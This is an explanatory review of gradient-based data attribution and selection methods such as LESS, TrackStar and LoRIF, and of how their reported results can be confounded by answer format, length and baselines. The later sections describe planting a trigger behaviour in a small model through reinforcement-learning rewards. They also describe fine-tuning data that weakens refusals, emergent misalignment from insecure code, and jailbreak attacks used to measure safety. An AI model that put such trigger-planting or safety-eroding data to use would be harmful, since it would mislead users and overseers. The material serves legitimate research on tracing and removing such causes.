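Format alone can align the gradients of two examples. Suppose a model gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.1 and gives 0.6 to a word that would begin a sentence. If the right answer is A, the errors are −0.9 for A, 0.1 for each other letter and 0.6 for the word. If the right answer to another question is B, the error is −0.9 for B and 0.1 for A, and the rest are unchanged. The two sets of errors have a cosine of 0.17, even if one question is about law and the other about chemistry, because both examples train the model to begin with a letter. If the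 model already gave each letter a probability of 0.25, the cosine would be −0.33.

Kim and colleagues then examined the data that LESS had selected in the original experiments. Each selection had a higher share of examples in the target's format than the pool did. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TyDiQA selection.

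For MMLU, LESS selected letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool, but that share was only 0.9%, so they made up about 3% of the selection, or roughly 450 of 13,533 pairs. LESS left out about four fifths of the letter answers available. Its avoidance of long answers had a larger effect on the selection, because long answers were 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the pairs selected.

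These results weaken the claim that LESS detects reasoning skills, but they don't refute its measured gains. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on data in the right format often raises benchmark scores. In the example above, learning to begin with a letter lowers the loss on every multiple-choice question, so the gradients correctly predict a benefit. This becomes a problem when a developer uses multiple-choice questions to represent a subject such as chemistry, because LESS might then prefer multiple-choice questions about films to good explanations of chemistry.

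The study's result is about broad skills and doesn't rule out that gradients contain information about particular facts. At most one in 64 of the comparisons between two versions of a benchmark involved the same question, so a strong link between two examples about the same fact would barely affect the average.

### Random selection is a strong competitor

The original gains have also been hard to reproduce with other data. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested LESS and several other methods on two larger collections, of over a million pairs and about 440,000 conversations. Nearly all the methods struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin. The researchers wanted a model that was good at many tasks, while LESS targets one ability at a time, so this was not a direct replication. They found that the variety of the data mattered more than its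 estimated quality. Choosing examples by length gave stable improvements, especially for Llama-3-8B, so a method could do well partly by favouring long texts.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) also found that random selection beat most methods, and only two did better. The best, RDS+, compares a model's internal representations of texts instead of its gradients, and it beat random selection at every size tested. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, it scored 50.8, compared with 50.9 for training on the whole pool. For smaller selections, the improvement over random selection did not justify the extra computation. A method similar to RDS+ had done worse than random selection on all three tests in the LESS paper, so a method's rank in one comparison is a poor guide to its rank in another.

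The wording of the target examples can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the same target examples, with small changes in wording or layout, and ran LESS on each. The overlap between selections, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 0.48 on Llama-2-7B and 0.40 on Qwen3-4B. At 0.40, two selections of equal size share about 57% of their examples. For GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the index on Qwen3-4B was only 0.13, so about three quarters of each selection differed between versions.

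The paper's own method, CIGA, is meant to be insensitive to wording and layout but sensitive to content, although the name "content-invariant" suggests the opposite. It selects a layer where the training updates are large but change little between versions of the same example. It then combines that layer's gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning from a separate text model. The average Jaccard index rose to 0.58 on Llama-2-7B and 0.49 on Qwen3-4B. But on TyDiQA with Qwen3-4B, CIGA was less stable than LESS, with an index of 0.50 compared with 0.63. The rewordings were also minor, so the test doesn't show whether CIGA would remain stable under the larger effect of a different answer format.

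Across five benchmarks, CIGA scored 2.1 points above random selection on Llama-2-7B and 1.0 point above it on Qwen3-4B. LESS was about 0.6 points above random selection on both models. On Llama-2-7B, LESS gained 5.1 points on TyDiQA but lost 1.9 on BBH and 0.3 on MMLU. The original experiment found a gain of 3.7 points on MMLU with the same model. Gu and colleagues added two more collections to the original pool, so the advantage of LESS seems to depend heavily on which data it can choose from.

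### Finding where a model learned a fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that the texts that state a fact are often different from the texts that made the model more likely to say it. People who want to know where a model learned a fact may be looking for either kind.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" describes a model with 8 billion parameters pretrained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and a search of the whole collection for sources of 5,415 facts. The search method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity after making two corrections. It divides each gradient entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. It also reduces the parts of the gradient that the test questions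 have in common. This partly remedies the format problem, because the questions use fixed phrases such as "is located in the following country", and texts that resemble the phrase would otherwise rank high for every question.

Chang and colleagues measured the search results in two ways. The *mean reciprocal rank* measures how high the search ranks texts that state the fact. It averages 1 divided by the position of the first such text, so if that text comes first for one question and fourth for another, the mean is 0.625. The tail-patch score measures influence as the rise in the answer's probability after one extra training step, averaged over the top ten texts. The table also gives the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten texts.

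| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding statements of a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding texts that changed the prediction. The dot product did badly on both measures because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients often ranked first.

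BM25's retrieval of the wrong statements does not fully explain the difference. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some already marked as stating the facts. Training on the marked sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's top ten.

Many influential texts make the answer more likely without stating the fact. When the model was asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top result was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but it may have based that answer only on the name. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top result said only that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were less informative. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top texts was a web page that repeated "this entry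 is only available in English" many times.

As in the LoRIF tests, the tail-patch score favours gradient methods and measures only the effect on the finished model. Chang and colleagues considered retraining too compute-intensive at this scale, so their results are weaker evidence about which texts the model originally learned a fact from.

The number of texts searched also affects the results. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 wrong candidates per fact, as earlier researchers had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences, it fell to 0.001. The version of TRAK they used did not normalise the gradients, and a few irrelevant texts with large gradients can distort the ranking more when there are millions of candidates.

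BM25 has an advantage in these tests because a text that states a fact usually contains the same names as the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, therefore paraphrases some of the facts so that the question and its source share fewer words. In its tests of fact tracing, data selection and detecting harmful training examples, no method was best at everything, and simpler methods that don't use gradients sometimes matched or beat the gradient methods.

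BM25 is the better starting point for checking whether a model's claim has a source, while TrackStar is more useful for finding which texts would make an answer more likely. TrackStar's top texts stated the facts more often for larger models and later in training, so the texts that support a claim and the texts that make it more likely may overlap more in models that have learned more facts.

### A planted behaviour

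A behaviour can come from training examples that look nothing like it, so a word search may not find its source. This makes gradient methods appealing but their results hard to check, because researchers seldom know the true cause. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) solved this problem by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Its test, BehaviorTrace, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and training favours those with higher rewards.

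Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten written examples established a weak association before 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used four responses to each prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". A successful attribution method should identify the responses that received this bonus.

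In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The gradient scores seemed to work well at first. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked responses that were correct, for three training runs. "Size only" ranks responses by the length of the gradient, without using the behaviour.

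| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

All three methods were more than four times as accurate as chance, but the one that ignored the behaviour did best in two of the three runs. This is because the training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If all four responses earn 0, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. If one earns a bonus of 8 and the others earn 0, the average is 2 and training favours the response with the bonus. The planted bonus therefore created large gradients at the steps where it appeared, so a method could find those steps from gradient size alone.

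The recorded gradients also combined all the responses from a step, so no method could identify which response had received the bonus. Among the steps where the model had learned something, every method did about as well as chance.

Nautiyal therefore computed separate gradients for new responses from saved models and tested whether the scores ranked responses containing "QZXBT" above others to the same prompt. By this stage, most responses contained it, so the others were unusual for the model. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, did at least as well as every gradient score. The next table shows the AUROC after adjusting for fluency.

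| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The first run suggests that gradient size identifies the behaviour and direction does not, while the second suggests the opposite. Even with the same saved model, a new set of responses lowered the second run's result for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not clearly different from chance.

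The one consistent positive result was that the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the gradient for those tokens in other responses, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30 in the three runs. When Nautiyal instead inserted "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, the cosines were close to zero or negative. The behaviour's signal may therefore exist in a few tokens but disappear when the gradient is averaged over a long response.

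These results show that a score four times better than chance can contain no information about the behaviour. They come from one small model and a meaningless word that a text search could find immediately, so they don't show that gradients always fail in reinforcement learning.

### Tracing weaker safety to fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a model on instruction data that looks harmless can make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to look for the examples responsible and, unlike Nautiyal, reported a clear success.

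Later work built on an experiment in which Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson used gradients to select 100 harmless-looking examples. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The selected examples were often lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Their format may therefore have been part of the cause, since training on brief, direct answers could make a model more likely to comply with any request.

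Reddy and colleagues began by studying *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers, to test whether the insecure examples were more similar. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Before the models had trained on insecure code, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552.

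The finished models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, which may confound these figures. Training on a text changes its loss and gradient, so part of the separation could reflect which examples the models had trained on rather than a link to harmful behaviour. The signal also did not transfer reliably between models. When the Qwen model's gradients were compared with harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the AUROC was 0.247, so the secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code.

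The main experiment is stronger because it tested the effect of removing examples. Reddy and colleagues scored the examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses. They computed the scores with their simplified version of LoRIF, using gradients from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned several models on the remaining data, which they called SafeTulu.

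The table shows the success rate (%) of an automated attack after fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs. The attack adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. For the "AI judge" column, a language model rated the safety of every example, and the researchers removed the worst-rated 20%.

| Model | All data | Random removal | AI judge | Gradient removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
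| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Gradient removal gave the lowest rate for every model. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The rate at which the models refused harmless requests changed by less than four percentage points, so they did not simply start refusing everything.

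The benefit was smaller and less certain for an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. The attack's success rate on Qwen fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, but the three runs on the full data varied so much that this difference is only about one and a half standard errors. The rate fell by 3.0 to 4.0 points for the other models.

The amount removed also mattered. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% of the data by gradient score gave an attack success rate of 39.0%, slightly worse than removing nothing. So not every high-scoring example is harmful, and beyond some point the method removes data that protects the model.

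Some of that protective data may already be in the first 20%. The method removed about 40% of two subsets about harmful requests, twice the average rate. One of the removed examples was a refusal to help with an illegal request. DATE-LM tests for this kind of mistake by mixing refusals of harmful requests into the ordinary training data. Jiao and colleagues found that attribution methods were much worse at identifying unsafe examples when these safe but similar texts were present.

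Reddy and colleagues also checked whether the method was just removing short texts. The removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the rest in six of the eleven largest subsets, and about as long or longer in the other five. Length therefore can't explain the whole selection, but it could explain some of the improvement in safety. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule this out, because removing examples at random leaves the average length unchanged.

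### What a fair comparison needs

Random selection is the most common comparison, but it differs from a gradient-based selection in format, length and topic. A better comparison is a random selection with the same mix of formats and lengths as the gradient-based one. If LESS selects 48% short answers for TyDiQA, the random selection should also contain 48% short answers. If the two selections then train equally good models, a developer can skip computing gradients and filter by format. For SafeTulu, the equivalent test would be to remove random examples that match those removed by gradient score in length and subset.

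A test should also include rankings that ignore the target. Gradient size alone matched the targeted scores in BehaviorTrace, and fluency did as well as any gradient score at distinguishing individual responses. Both rankings take little extra compute once the gradients are available. The comparison with gradient size is still needed when the gradients are normalised, because Nautiyal's cosine score removes size yet did no better overall than size alone. The steps that trained the model differed from the others in direction as well as size.

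Repeated training runs are necessary but not always enough. A confidence interval from one run shows how much the result might vary with other examples from that run, but not how much it would vary across training runs. BehaviorTrace gave different answers for new runs and for new responses from the same model, and LESS chose different data after small changes in the wording of the target. A result is more convincing if it holds across new training runs, new responses and small changes in the target's wording.

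The most direct check is to retrain the model without the highest-ranked examples and compare it with a model retrained without a matched group of the same size. Training only on the selected examples, as in the LESS experiments, shows that they are enough to produce an effect, but not that the original model depended on them. In both tests, near-copies should be kept or removed together.

These checks also assume that nobody is trying to influence the result. But Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant in distributed training, where several parties train a shared model on their own data, can distort attribution scores.
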